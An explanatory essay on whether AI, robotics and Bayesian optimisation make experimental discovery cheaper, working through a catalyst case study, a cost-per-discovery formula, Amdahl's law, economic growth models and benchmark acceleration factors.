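# Whether AI and automation make experimental discovery cheaper, and at which steps

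## The steps of an experiment and what each one costs

Experimental discovery means learning something new about the physical world by making or changing something and measuring the result. Chemistry, materials science and much of biology advance this way. Every result costs money because it requires people to plan the test and prepare the samples, chemicals to make them, and time on an instrument that a laboratory had to buy. Over the past two decades, researchers have handed parts of this work to software and robots, and many of them expect this to make discoveries cheaper. The savings depend on which parts of the work the machines take over and how much of the total cost those parts accounted for.

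In a data-generating field, testing a claim requires new physical measurements. In mathematics, by contrast, proof rather than experiment establishes a claim, as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, and a computer can cheaply check every line of a proof written in a formal language. A chemist with a good idea still has to make the compound and test it, often more than once because measurements are noisy. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how much evidence AI-assisted claims need, argues that automated laboratories are hard to scale partly because an experiment costs far more than a page of generated text.

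### One catalyst recipe, from question to validation

*Active learning streamlines development of high performance catalysts for higher alcohol synthesis* (Suvarna, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an ETH Zurich group's search for a better catalyst in enough detail to follow the costs step by step. The group wanted to turn syngas, a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, into alcohols with two or more carbon atoms, which are used as chemicals and fuel additives.

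Choosing the question took little besides skilled thinking time. The best catalysts in the literature produced about 0.3 grams of these alcohols an hour per gram of catalyst, while the related industrial process for methanol yields more than 1 gram. The group had already found that zirconium oxide improved catalysts containing pairs of iron, cobalt and copper, which raised the question of what all four metals would do together.

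Designing the tests also took thinking, along with some computing. The metal proportions, the temperature, the ratio of the two gases and the gas flow rate could be combined in about five billion ways. The researchers set limits on each variable, fitted a statistical model to 31 results from their earlier catalysts, and planned to test recipes in rounds of six.

Preparing the samples requires hands-on labour. For each recipe, someone dissolved metal salts in ethanol, added tartaric acid drop by drop during 12 hours of stirring, evaporated the solvent, dried the gel for another 12 hours, ground it to powder and baked it for 3 hours. Each batch takes more than a day, but most of that is waiting, so the wage bill depends on how many batches one person can keep going at once. This step also adds the cost of reagents and consumables (the items an experiment uses up, such as solvents and pipette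 tips).

To run the test, a researcher loaded 50 milligrams of catalyst into each of four parallel high-pressure reactors, treated it with hydrogen for 4 hours and then fed in syngas at 50 bar. The main cost of this step is equipment, which is a fixed cost because the laboratory pays for the reactors whether it runs six tests or six hundred. Measuring took instrument time. A gas chromatograph, which separates a gas mixture so that a detector can gauge each component, sampled the output every 2 hours, and the researchers averaged three readings from between about 8 and 12 hours into the run. Each recipe therefore occupied a reactor for about 16 hours, and a round of six needed at least two loads. Other equipment can be much faster. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that tests 30 catalysts in two hours, though for a different reaction, the electrical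 conversion of carbon dioxide.

Analysis was mostly the arithmetic of converting detector signals into amounts of each product and checking that the carbon going in matched the carbon coming out to within 5%. Odd results take up the skilled time. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign in flow chemistry, where the ingredients react while a pump pushes them through tubing. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero. Either no product had formed or the analysis had missed it, and finding out which meant going back to the raw spectrum.

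The ETH researchers refitted their model after every round to decide what to test next. It proposed some recipes likely to beat the best so far and others from regions with little data, and the researchers picked six by hand. Once, when the algorithm's proposals had reached the highest gas flow allowed, the researchers doubled the limit, and output rose from about 0.7 grams to 0.9 and then 1.1. Decisions like that take thinking time. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues tracked the hours in a search for a light-driven catalyst at the University of Liverpool, described in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. According to figures cited by Möller and colleagues, the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes for each.

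The ETH group needed more instrument time for validation. They ran the best catalyst for 150 hours, as long as a dozen ordinary tests, to check its stability, and it kept producing at least 1 gram an hour. Another round of six tests reached roughly the same output.

The search took 86 experiments, or 104 with a third phase that also tried to reduce by-products. Neither figure includes the 31 earlier results used for the first model, which also cost money to produce. Suvarna and colleagues calculate that the search cost over 90% less than a traditional programme would have. They based this comparison on the hundreds to thousands of tests that such studies usually need, and did not run a traditional programme themselves.

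### Automation, selection, prediction and language-model agents

Four different things go by the name of AI-driven experimentation, and they act on different lines of the bill.

Automation means that machines do the handling, whether or not they also choose what to do. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early landmark, the peptide synthesiser that Merrifield built in the 1960s, which performed a complex sequence of reactions that a chemist had fixed in advance. Automation saves hands-on labour, though seldom all of it. The Liverpool search used six robotic stations, but people still made the light-absorbing particles (which took 72 hours of stirring), checked that two batches matched, replaced the stock solutions at least every four days, and ground one powder with a pestle and mortar so that it would flow.

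In experiment selection, an algorithm decides which test to run next. This was almost the only step automated in the ETH search, which used Bayesian optimisation to propose recipes while people did the preparation and loading. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to pick the next experiment. Any savings therefore came from running fewer tests.

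In prediction, a model's estimate replaces a measurement. Bayesian optimisation also makes predictions, but uses them only to choose a recipe, which the laboratory then measures. Huerta and colleagues propose using neural networks that estimate the energies of atoms and the forces between them to screen thousands of candidate catalysts before using any robot time on them. A good filter saves all the later costs for the candidates it rejects, but it doesn't reduce the cost of making the rest, which can be the harder part. Bassen, Stiles and colleagues (2026) write in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* that AI has rapidly raised the rate at which researchers predict new materials, but actual discovery has lagged behind because someone must still design a series of reactions that yields the material.

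A language-model agent is a large language model that works through several steps using tools such as code, databases and laboratory software. It mostly replaces thinking and programming time. In Möller and colleagues' system, the agent turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a program, Bayesian optimisation inside the program picks most of the experiments, and the agent interprets results when needed. Other groups let the language model propose experiments itself, and *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. At Liverpool, an agent needed about one hour of reasoning where the chemists had needed 34.7, but the chemists' catalyst was more active on average. Language models add interfaces, knowledge and planning to the laboratory, but its physical side stays as demanding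 as before. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that they inherit the laboratory's engineering requirements.

A self-driving laboratory combines automation with selection. Software chooses the next experiment, machines carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. This repeated cycle of choosing, running and analysing is called a closed loop, and a series of experiments towards one stated goal is called a campaign. King does not call automated equipment a self-driving laboratory if it lacks this loop. The ETH search had the loop, but people carried out the experiments, so it is not a self-driving laboratory either. Prediction and language-model agents are optional.

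Even with all of this in place, expensive equipment can sit idle. The flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues lasted 128 hours, but the platform was busy for only 34 of them and the agent for a little over 2. Most of the remaining time was nights and a stop of almost two days to prepare hardware. One response is to share the machines through a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that outside users operate remotely and pay to use instead of buying the equipment. Huerta and colleagues describe one at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of them work, with more than 80 major instruments and software that translates a goal in plain language into instrument commands. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, see central facilities and networks of laboratories as ways to widen access.

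### From Adam to laboratories directed by language models

Closed loops predate the term "self-driving laboratory". Chen and colleagues report that chemists used them to optimise reaction conditions in the 1970s and 1980s, and King dates the first AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment to 1990. The robot scientist Adam, whose results King's group published in 2009, went further by forming its own hypotheses.

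Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but had not found the genes that encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot Adam looked for these genes. Its software searched databases for genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms, then for similar genes in yeast, and treated each match as a hypothesis. From a logical model of yeast metabolism, the software derived a testable consequence, for instance that a strain lacking the gene would grow differently with a certain nutrient added. Robot arms and liquid handlers then set up the cultures for up to 1,000 experiments a day, with a typical run of four days, and plate readers measured growth by how cloudy each culture became. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. People repeated three of these by hand and found support for six more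 in the literature.

Human staff only had to supply the robot with yeast strains and consumables, but Sparkes and colleagues did not yet consider such robots "cost-effective" compared with human scientists, because labs had to buy, service and maintain them and train users. They expected costs to fall as laboratory automation spread.

Adam's successor, Eve, applied the approach to drug screening, and in the following decade chemists and materials scientists built many specialised systems. In 2020 Burger and colleagues presented a mobile robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory, searching for a better photocatalyst. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes the robot's method as a Bayesian search over ten variables. In 2023 Coscientist introduced language models, using GPT-4 to search documentation, write code and run chemistry on automated equipment. By 2026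 OpenAI's GPT-5 had guided six rounds of protein-synthesis experiments in a cloud laboratory, and Chen and colleagues had combined a language-model planner, Bayesian optimisation and a two-armed robot to run 15 rounds of a dye-removal experiment without human intervention. People still do some of the work. A technician must certify in person that the vials are in the right places before the flow-chemistry robot of Möller and colleagues will start.

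### Cost per experiment, per data point and per confirmed discovery

Any of these systems can look cheap or expensive depending on what you divide the spending by. Cost per experiment divides it by the number of tests run. Cost per data point divides it by the number of measurements. One test can yield many measurements, so a fuller plate or a faster detector lowers the cost per data point even if each test costs more. Cost per confirmed discovery divides all spending, including spending on failures, by the number of results that survive validation.

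The robot Adam started 1,000 cultures a day and produced data points in bulk, but it made only 12 discoveries, and more data would not necessarily have led to more. In one case, Adam concluded from tests with 11 nutrients that a gene encoded a certain enzyme. The gene was also known to help regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model of yeast left out that kind of regulation.

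Möller and colleagues compare the monetary cost of a campaign run by their agent with that of an earlier campaign in which people directed the Bayesian optimisation. Both campaigns used the same robot and the same reaction.

| | Directed by people | Directed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
| Total cost | €232.51 | €202.58 |
| Cost per experiment | €4.65 | €8.81 |
| Experiments with zero yield | 27 | 2 |
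| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |

With the agent, the cost per experiment nearly doubled because the language-model calls cost more than the chemistry they directed. The total cost still fell by 13% because the agent's campaign ended after fewer than half as many experiments. The agent's campaign was the cheaper way to make the discovery if a yield of 55% was enough. But if the process required 65%, €202.58 had been spent on the agent's campaign without finding suitable conditions, although the conditions it did find used less material. The comparison covers only one campaign of each kind, and the totals are so small that they almost certainly exclude a chemist's salary and the price of the robot.

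The number of discoveries can also change after the money is spent. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory that makes inorganic powders, became known in 2023 for 43 new materials. *Nature* later corrected the paper, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* now describes the result as target compounds the laboratory successfully made, rather than a settled discovery of 43 new materials. The correction didn't change the cost of each synthesis, but it raised the cost per confirmed new material by an amount that depends on how many of the 43 still count as new.

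## How savings at one step change the cost of a discovery

How much a cheaper step saves depends on what else the laboratory has to pay for, including campaigns that fail. A short formula combines these costs:

cost per confirmed discovery = (K + n(h + l + r + t) + V) / q

K is the fixed cost charged to the campaign, such as a share of a robot's price. The campaign runs n experiments, and each one costs h in thinking time, l in hands-on labour, r in reagents and consumables, and t in instrument time. It yields one candidate, which costs V to validate and has a chance q of surviving validation. Dividing by q adds the cost of the failures. If one candidate in four survives, a laboratory pays for an average of four campaigns per confirmed discovery.

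This is a simplification. Real campaigns can yield several candidates or none, and a failed campaign can produce data that make the next one cheaper.

### A worked example

A hypothetical campaign runs 100 experiments to produce one candidate. Each experiment costs $200, made up of $60 in thinking time, $80 in hands-on labour, $40 in reagents and consumables, and $20 in instrument time. Validating the candidate costs $10,000, and there is no fixed cost, so the campaign costs $30,000. One candidate in four survives validation, so a confirmed discovery costs $120,000 on average.

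The table shows how four improvements would change that figure. Reducing the cost of hands-on labour to zero requires a robot, which adds $6,000 to the cost of each campaign. The last two columns repeat the calculation with validation ten times as expensive and with ten times as many experiments.

| Cost per confirmed discovery | Original example | Validation costs $100,000 | 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
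| No improvement | $120,000 | $480,000 | $840,000 |
| Free thinking | $96,000 | $456,000 | $600,000 |
| Free hands-on labour, with robot | $112,000 | $472,000 | $544,000 |
| A fifth of the experiments | $56,000 | $416,000 | $200,000 |
| Double the chance of survival | $60,000 | $240,000 | $420,000 |

In the original example, running fewer experiments saves the most, because each avoided experiment saves labour, materials and instrument time as well as thinking. The robot saves the least, because it replaces $8,000 of labour per campaign but costs $6,000.

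Which improvement saves the most depends on the assumed numbers. When validation costs more than $12,000, doubling the chance of survival saves more than cutting the experiments to a fifth, because it reduces the number of whole campaigns needed, including their validation. When validation costs $100,000, every other improvement saves less than 14%. Drug development is an extreme case, since clinical trials cost far more than most laboratory searches. The robot loses money in campaigns of fewer than 75 experiments and saves more than making the thinking free only in campaigns of more than 300. Even this overstates the robot's savings in longer campaigns, which would normally be charged more of its price.

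The example may also overstate how much would be saved if thinking were free. The Liverpool chemists spent about 13 minutes reasoning per experiment, which would cost $13 at $60 an hour. If thinking cost $13 per experiment instead of $60, making it free would lower the cost of a discovery by about 5% rather than 20%.

Savings at different steps also overlap. Once the number of experiments per discovery falls from 100 to 20, making the thinking free saves only $4,800 per discovery instead of $24,000, because there are fewer experiments to think about. For the same reason, a laboratory can afford to think much harder about each experiment if this lets it run fewer of them. If extra thinking causes the cut to 20, it can cost up to $860 per experiment before the discovery costs $120,000 again. Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry agent is a mild example, since it nearly doubled the cost per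 experiment but lowered the total cost.

Software that makes choosing candidates cheaper can also choose worse ones. If the software were free but only one in five of its candidates passed validation, instead of one in four, a discovery would still cost $120,000.

### Amdahl's law

There is a general limit to what improving one step can achieve. Suppose a step makes up a share p of the total cost and someone makes it s times cheaper. The other costs, 1 − p, stay the same, and the improved step now costs p/s. The total therefore falls by a factor of

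1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole system runs when only part of it speeds up.

Thinking costs $6,000 of the $30,000 campaign, so p is 0.2 and savings on thinking can cut the cost of a discovery by at most a factor of 1.25, from $120,000 to $96,000. Making thinking ten times cheaper already gives a factor of 1.22, so making it free would add little. Even if all 100 experiments were free, a discovery would still cost $40,000 because of validation.

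The law also applies to time, but a step's share of the time can be very different from its share of the cost. In the ETH catalyst search, preparing and testing a round of six recipes took at least 59 hours. If analysing the results and choosing the next six recipes took another eight hours, doing both instantly would speed up the round by a factor of at most 1.14. In the flow-chemistry campaign, free language-model calls would have reduced the cost substantially, but an agent that responded instantly would have shortened the campaign by only about 2%.

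Running steps side by side can also save time without saving money on reagents. A second set of reactors could test all six recipes in one load instead of two, cutting about 16 hours from each round.

Amdahl's law treats the number of experiments and the chance of success as fixed, but better thinking can change both. An algorithm that makes 80 of the 100 experiments unnecessary improves only the thinking, but it cuts the cost of a discovery by more than half, well past the 1.25 limit. The main question is therefore how far thinking can replace experiments, and economists make different assumptions about this in their models.

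### Research as a chain of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. They assume the tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. As machines become abundant, research output comes to depend on the scarcest input, in their model human researchers. A single burst of automation then raises the amount of research but usually leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Growth stays higher only if automation continues, so that the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

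They connect this to Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones grow. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The same effect appears on a small scale in the worked example, where making the thinking free raises validation from 33% of the campaign's cost to 42%, although validation itself costs the same as before.

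In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report in *AI in Science* his calculation that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same figure as the maximum gain when one third of the work is sped up.

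Aghion and his co-authors list carrying out experiments among the research tasks that have already benefited from automation, and they don't single out physical experiments as the slow task. Their result depends on the tasks being complements. If tasks could easily replace each other, output would depend on the most plentiful input, and growth would explode even without automation. They consider this a reason to reject easy substitution.

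Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the same kind of model to ask how much faster a given research budget could produce progress. He combines the outputs of all the tasks in a generalised mean:

(average of xᶿ)^(1/θ)

Here x is the output of each task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. With θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. With θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, in which low values count for more. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and the output of one becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite but the harmonic mean only doubles.

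About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if the machines doing this third of the work became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25 when θ = −1. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 because it leaves out substitution. The money saved buys 1.5 times as much of the remaining human work, and the unlimited machine output makes up for some of the scarce human work, which multiplies the gain by another 1.5. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges does the rest without improving, the factor is 1.44.

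The gains become much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. If all the machines, including microscopes and centrifuges, became infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks would give a fourfold gain, and automating 90% would give a 225-fold gain. If half of the non-labour work stayed as it is, Jones's equations would give gains of about 2.25-fold and 18-fold instead. He concludes that progress may accelerate only modestly in fields where experiments are a large share of the tasks, such as drug development and particle physics.

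All of these numbers depend on θ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones relies on his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But that study compared teams made up of different people, so it measured how colleagues' contributions combine, and thinking and experiments might combine differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

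### Research as a search through candidates

The task models describe substitution with a single number. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models one way substitution happens. A researcher has a long list of candidates, such as molecules that might bind to a protein, and a predictive model that estimates each one's chance of success. The researcher tests the most promising first and works down the list, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test.

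Suppose a success is worth $10,000 and a test costs $200. Only candidates with at least a 2% chance of success are worth testing. If the list has 20 candidates with a 3% chance each and 200 with a 1% chance, the researcher tests only the 20, stopping at the first success. The search takes about 15 tests and costs about $3,000 on average, and it succeeds 46% of the time.

A better predictive model can shorten or lengthen this search. It might show that two of the top 20 candidates have a 25% chance each and the others almost none. The researcher would then test at most two candidates and succeed nearly as often for about $350. Or it might show that 50 of the 200 weaker candidates have a 3% chance, which makes 70 candidates worth testing. The average search then takes 29 tests and costs almost twice as much as the original, but succeeds 88% of the time. *Superhuman science*, which models innovation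 as a search with several costly stages, also finds that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for testing.

Faster tests can also reduce the number of tests. When each test takes months, it makes sense to run many at once, but then the researcher can't stop after the first success. Running all 20 tests together costs $4,000, about $1,000 more than the average for running them one at a time, with the same chance of success. Agrawal and his co-authors therefore expect better prediction to be most useful when tests are fast enough to run in sequence, and they see self-driving laboratories as one way to make tests that fast.

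In this model, prediction can replace almost all tests but never the last one, because a candidate counts as a success only after passing a test. The basic version treats a positive test as conclusive, so it leaves out the costly validation failures that q stands for.

The group's 2026 paper extends the idea to the whole of research. It multiplies the productivity of four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. Doubling the productivity of any stage doubles the total, so slow testing holds research back but doesn't cap the gains from the other stages, whereas under Amdahl's law it would. Gains from design are limited, however, because the group measures design productivity by the chance that a test succeeds, which cannot exceed 100%. A team whose tests succeed 1% of the time can gain at most a factor of 100 from better designs. The group also assumes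 that human judgement will stay indispensable at some stages, which is disputable given how quickly AI is improving.

### The dispute over intelligence and physical experiments

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, started much of the recent debate with his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding more of one input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what would limit the benefit.

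He accepts that experiments are one of the limits. Cells grow at their own speed, animal studies can take months and human trials often take years. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last. In particle physics, he doubts that even a superintelligent theorist would get much further without new data, except perhaps by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

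But Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He attributes more than half of the field's progress to roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Since many such discoveries don't depend on each other, large numbers of AI systems could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that this would speed them up at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because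 some experiments would still need time and repetition.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. A list of successful discoveries leaves out the clever ideas that failed when someone tested them, so it makes cleverness look more reliable than it is. CRISPR may also have been delayed partly because researchers lacked data and tools, not because they needed a better thinker. Agrawal and colleagues add that it is reasonable to discount optimistic forecasts from the heads of AI companies, because such forecasts help them raise money.

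The main reply to Amodei is that physical experiments determine how fast discovery proceeds, so more ideas are of limited use if the laboratory can't test them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where software can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and check them at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result often settles only part of the question.

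Jones answers Amodei directly. With θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. If more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of artificial geniuses won't achieve that acceleration. In the worked example, thinking is 43% of the labour bill, so software alone would fall short of Jones's threshold. Robots would have to take over some of the hands-on work to reach it.

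The two positions are closer than they look. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or by instructing people, rather than an AI that only analyses data. Such a system could pass Jones's threshold if robots did the hands-on work, which remains a bottleneck as long as people do it. So a large part of the disagreement is about how soon robots can do laboratory work. Greater intelligence could speed that up but doesn't guarantee it.

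However, better thinking may reduce the number of experiments needed. The ETH group's model kept the catalyst search short, and a better model might have needed even fewer experiments. Researchers can measure this saving by comparing how many experiments different methods need to reach the same target. Better thinking can also change the kind of experiment needed. Amodei suggests that AI could develop cell tests that replace some animal experiments, or laboratory models that predict human responses more accurately and so reduce the number of clinical trials. These changes would lower V or raise q in the formula.

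This is a fair objection to models with a fixed list of tasks. Coey (2025) argues similarly that, in the wider economy, when one sector improves much faster than another, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes for what the slow sector produces. One commenter in a GreaterWrong discussion of Amodei's essay goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

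Still, it is easier to reduce the number of experiments in a search than to do without the experiments that confirm its result. The ETH group ran its stability test for 150 hours to see how the catalyst behaved over that time. A model could eventually forecast this, but someone would first have to run enough long tests to show that its forecasts were reliable. The counter-reply is therefore strongest for searches through many similar candidates and weaker for new kinds of material or treatment, where there are few past results to learn from.

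### Why cheaper experiments can raise total spending

A lower cost per discovery can lead a company to spend more. Suppose a discovery is worth $100,000 to a company. If finding one costs $120,000 on average, the company won't look for it. If better selection of experiments lowers the average cost to $56,000, the search becomes worthwhile, and the company's spending rises from zero to an average of $56,000 per discovery.

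The same thing can happen within a single search. In the example with 220 candidates, a test cost $200 and only the 20 best candidates were worth testing. If automation lowers the cost of a test to $80, any candidate with at least a 0.8% chance of success is worth testing, including the 200 with a 1% chance. The average number of tests rises from 15 to 62, and average spending rises from about $3,000 to $5,000. The extra spending is worthwhile because the chance of success doubles to 93% and the cost per success falls by about a fifth.

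Better predictions can have the same effect, since a test is worth more when the candidate is more likely to succeed. Agrawal and colleagues expect investment in AI to encourage investment in testing capacity, which would make better AI more valuable. They warn that this may not happen without policy support, because moving to fast testing requires costly reorganisation. These are predictions from a model. How much spending rises in practice depends on how many worthwhile candidates fell just below the old cut-off.

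Running more campaigns also creates more validation work. In the original worked example, lowering the cost of an experiment from $200 to $80 reduces the cost of a campaign from $30,000 to $18,000. If the laboratory responds by running twice as many campaigns, it spends $36,000, more than half of it on validation.

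## Choosing experiments by algorithm

Selection algorithms aim to lower n, the number of experiments in the cost formula. Lowering n saved the most in the original worked example, but not all of these algorithms achieve it. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on two reaction problems in which Bayesian optimisation did best, while two older algorithms did worse than random guessing or only slightly better. Chemists began using Bayesian optimisation for real reactions around 2018, and it is now the usual choice.

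### One round of Bayesian optimisation

A campaign starts with a few results, either from earlier work or from a first set of tests spread over the possible conditions. The software fits a statistical model to these results. For chemical reactions this is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of every untested condition, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so the uncertainty grows with distance from the tested conditions.

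Similarity is easy to define for temperatures but harder for solvents. The simplest approach treats every pair of solvents as equally different. Desimpel and colleagues report that detailed chemical descriptions sometimes work only slightly better than this, or even worse.

The software then scores the untested conditions. A common score is the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

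expected improvement = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction (as a standard deviation) and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A condition can score well because its predicted result is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

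Suppose a chemist is looking for the temperature that gives the highest yield, and the best yield so far is 60% at 80 °C. The table shows three candidate temperatures before and after the next test, with yields and improvements in percentage points.

| Temperature | Prediction before | Expected improvement | Prediction after | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 62 ± 2 | 2.2 | 62 ± 2 | 0.0 |
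| 120 °C | 55 ± 15 | 3.8 | tested: 70 | – |
| 130 °C | 50 ± 15 | 2.3 | 62 ± 9 | 0.9 |

The test at 85 °C has an 84% chance of beating 60%, but probably not by much. The test at 120 °C has only a 37% chance, but it could beat 60% by a lot, so it gets the highest score. The chemist runs it and gets 70%, 15 points above the prediction.

The software now updates the model. If yields at 120 °C and 130 °C have a correlation of 0.8 in the model, the prediction for 130 °C rises by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points and its uncertainty falls from 15 to 9. The prediction for 85 °C stays the same because it is too far from 120 °C, but a yield of 62% is no longer an improvement. The next test is therefore at 130 °C.

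The score also helps researchers decide when to stop testing. A $200 test with an expected gain of 0.9 points of yield pays for itself only if each point is worth about $220 or more. This calculation slightly undervalues the test, because the result would also improve later choices. According to Desimpel and colleagues, researchers usually stop after a fixed number of tests, when a result passes a set threshold, or when little uncertainty is left.

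Many laboratories run several tests per round. *Optimize Before You Synthesize* (2026) describes a search for the synthesis temperature and time that make a lithium compound conduct ions best. The researchers began with ten random conditions and then made two samples per round. To keep the software from proposing two nearly identical conditions, they gave it a made-up result for the first before it chose the second. Larger rounds save time, but the software has to choose each test in a round without knowing the results of the others.

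### Measuring the savings

The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments that two methods need to reach the same target:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the algorithm

The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = algorithm's best result / reference method's best result

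The most common reference method is random search, partly because its progress follows a simple formula. Let F(y) be the share of all possible recipes that score y or less. One random pick scores y or less with probability F(y), and n independent picks all do so with probability F(y)ⁿ. The typical best score after n picks is the y for which this probability is one half:

1/2 = F(y)ⁿ

Random search needs about 69 tests for an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, since F(y) is 0.99 and n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99. An algorithm that finds such a recipe in 12 tests has an acceleration factor of just under 6. The same chance of finding a recipe in the top 10% takes 7 random tests, and in the top 0.1% it takes 693. Random search is therefore reasonable when a fairly good result is enough.

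This also means that the acceleration factor depends on the target. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, ran simulated campaigns in which the factor kept rising until the algorithm had found the best recipe. Their review of published results gives two factors for one search for tough mechanical structures. The factor was 18 when the target was the best structure from a grid search, which tests evenly spaced designs, and 56 when the target was the best structure the algorithm found within a time budget.

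The enhancement factor has a ceiling, because no algorithm can beat the best possible recipe and a single random pick typically gives the median result. If the best yield is 90% and the median is 60%, the factor can't exceed 1.5. The factor also depends on where the scale's zero is. Raising a melting point from 50 °C to 100 °C gives a factor of 2 in degrees Celsius but only about 1.15 in kelvin. The acceleration factor is more useful for estimating costs because it is based on the number of experiments.

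### What the benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies by searching for the term "self-driving lab", but only about 40% compared their method directly with another. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

In the worked example, where a discovery costs $120,000, a factor of 6 would lower the cost to about $53,000, and a factor of 1.3 only to about $102,000. These savings assume that the laboratory would otherwise have used the reference method.

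The factors tend to be higher in searches with more variables. Among the 33 factors that the review lists individually, the median is 2.5 for searches with up to three variables, just under 8 for four to six, and 9 for seven or more. One reason is that random search gets worse very quickly as variables are added. If good results require each variable to lie in the best fifth of its range, 4% of recipes qualify with two variables but only 0.03% with five. Random search then needs about 17 tests with two variables and almost 2,200 with five. Searches with many variables are also hard for algorithms. Masui, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse modeling based Bayesian optimization for experimental design* that optimising many synthesis variables efficiently "remains challenging".

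The advantage also changes during a campaign. The enhancement factor over random search typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 experiments for a search with five variables. It then fell slowly, because the order of the tests matters less once a laboratory has tested much of the space. Even at the peak, the algorithm's best result was at most about twice as good as random search's. Some studies reported factors of up to 23, but those factors compared how many good candidates each method had found.

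The median of 6 is a rough guide at best, because the benchmarks behind it differ so much. By the review's count, only 7 of the 33 listed factors come from new physical experiments, while 19 come from replaying old data and 7 from computational models. In a replay, the algorithm picks recipes from a table of past experiments, and the software looks up the results. Replays are cheap and can be run thousands of times, but the algorithm can choose only recipes that someone has already tested, and repeating a recipe returns the same recorded measurement, including any errors.

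The highest factor, 100, is one of the 19 from old data. Researchers fitted a model to measurements of palladium films, then used it to simulate both the algorithm and random sampling. The algorithm took 100 steps to match 10,000 simulated random samples.

The seven physical benchmarks have a higher median, 18, but several of them don't measure what the headline suggests:

- A factor of 37.5 comes from a search for light-emitting nanocrystals. The researchers first made 150 samples spread evenly over the space, and the algorithm beat the best of them in four rounds. The factor is 150 divided by 4. But the algorithm had learned from those 150 samples, so the whole search took more experiments than the reference.
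- A factor of 20 for catalysts seems to be a replay, since the review's text says that the study used an existing dataset.
- A factor of 10 compares two versions of Bayesian optimisation, one of which had extra information from simulations.

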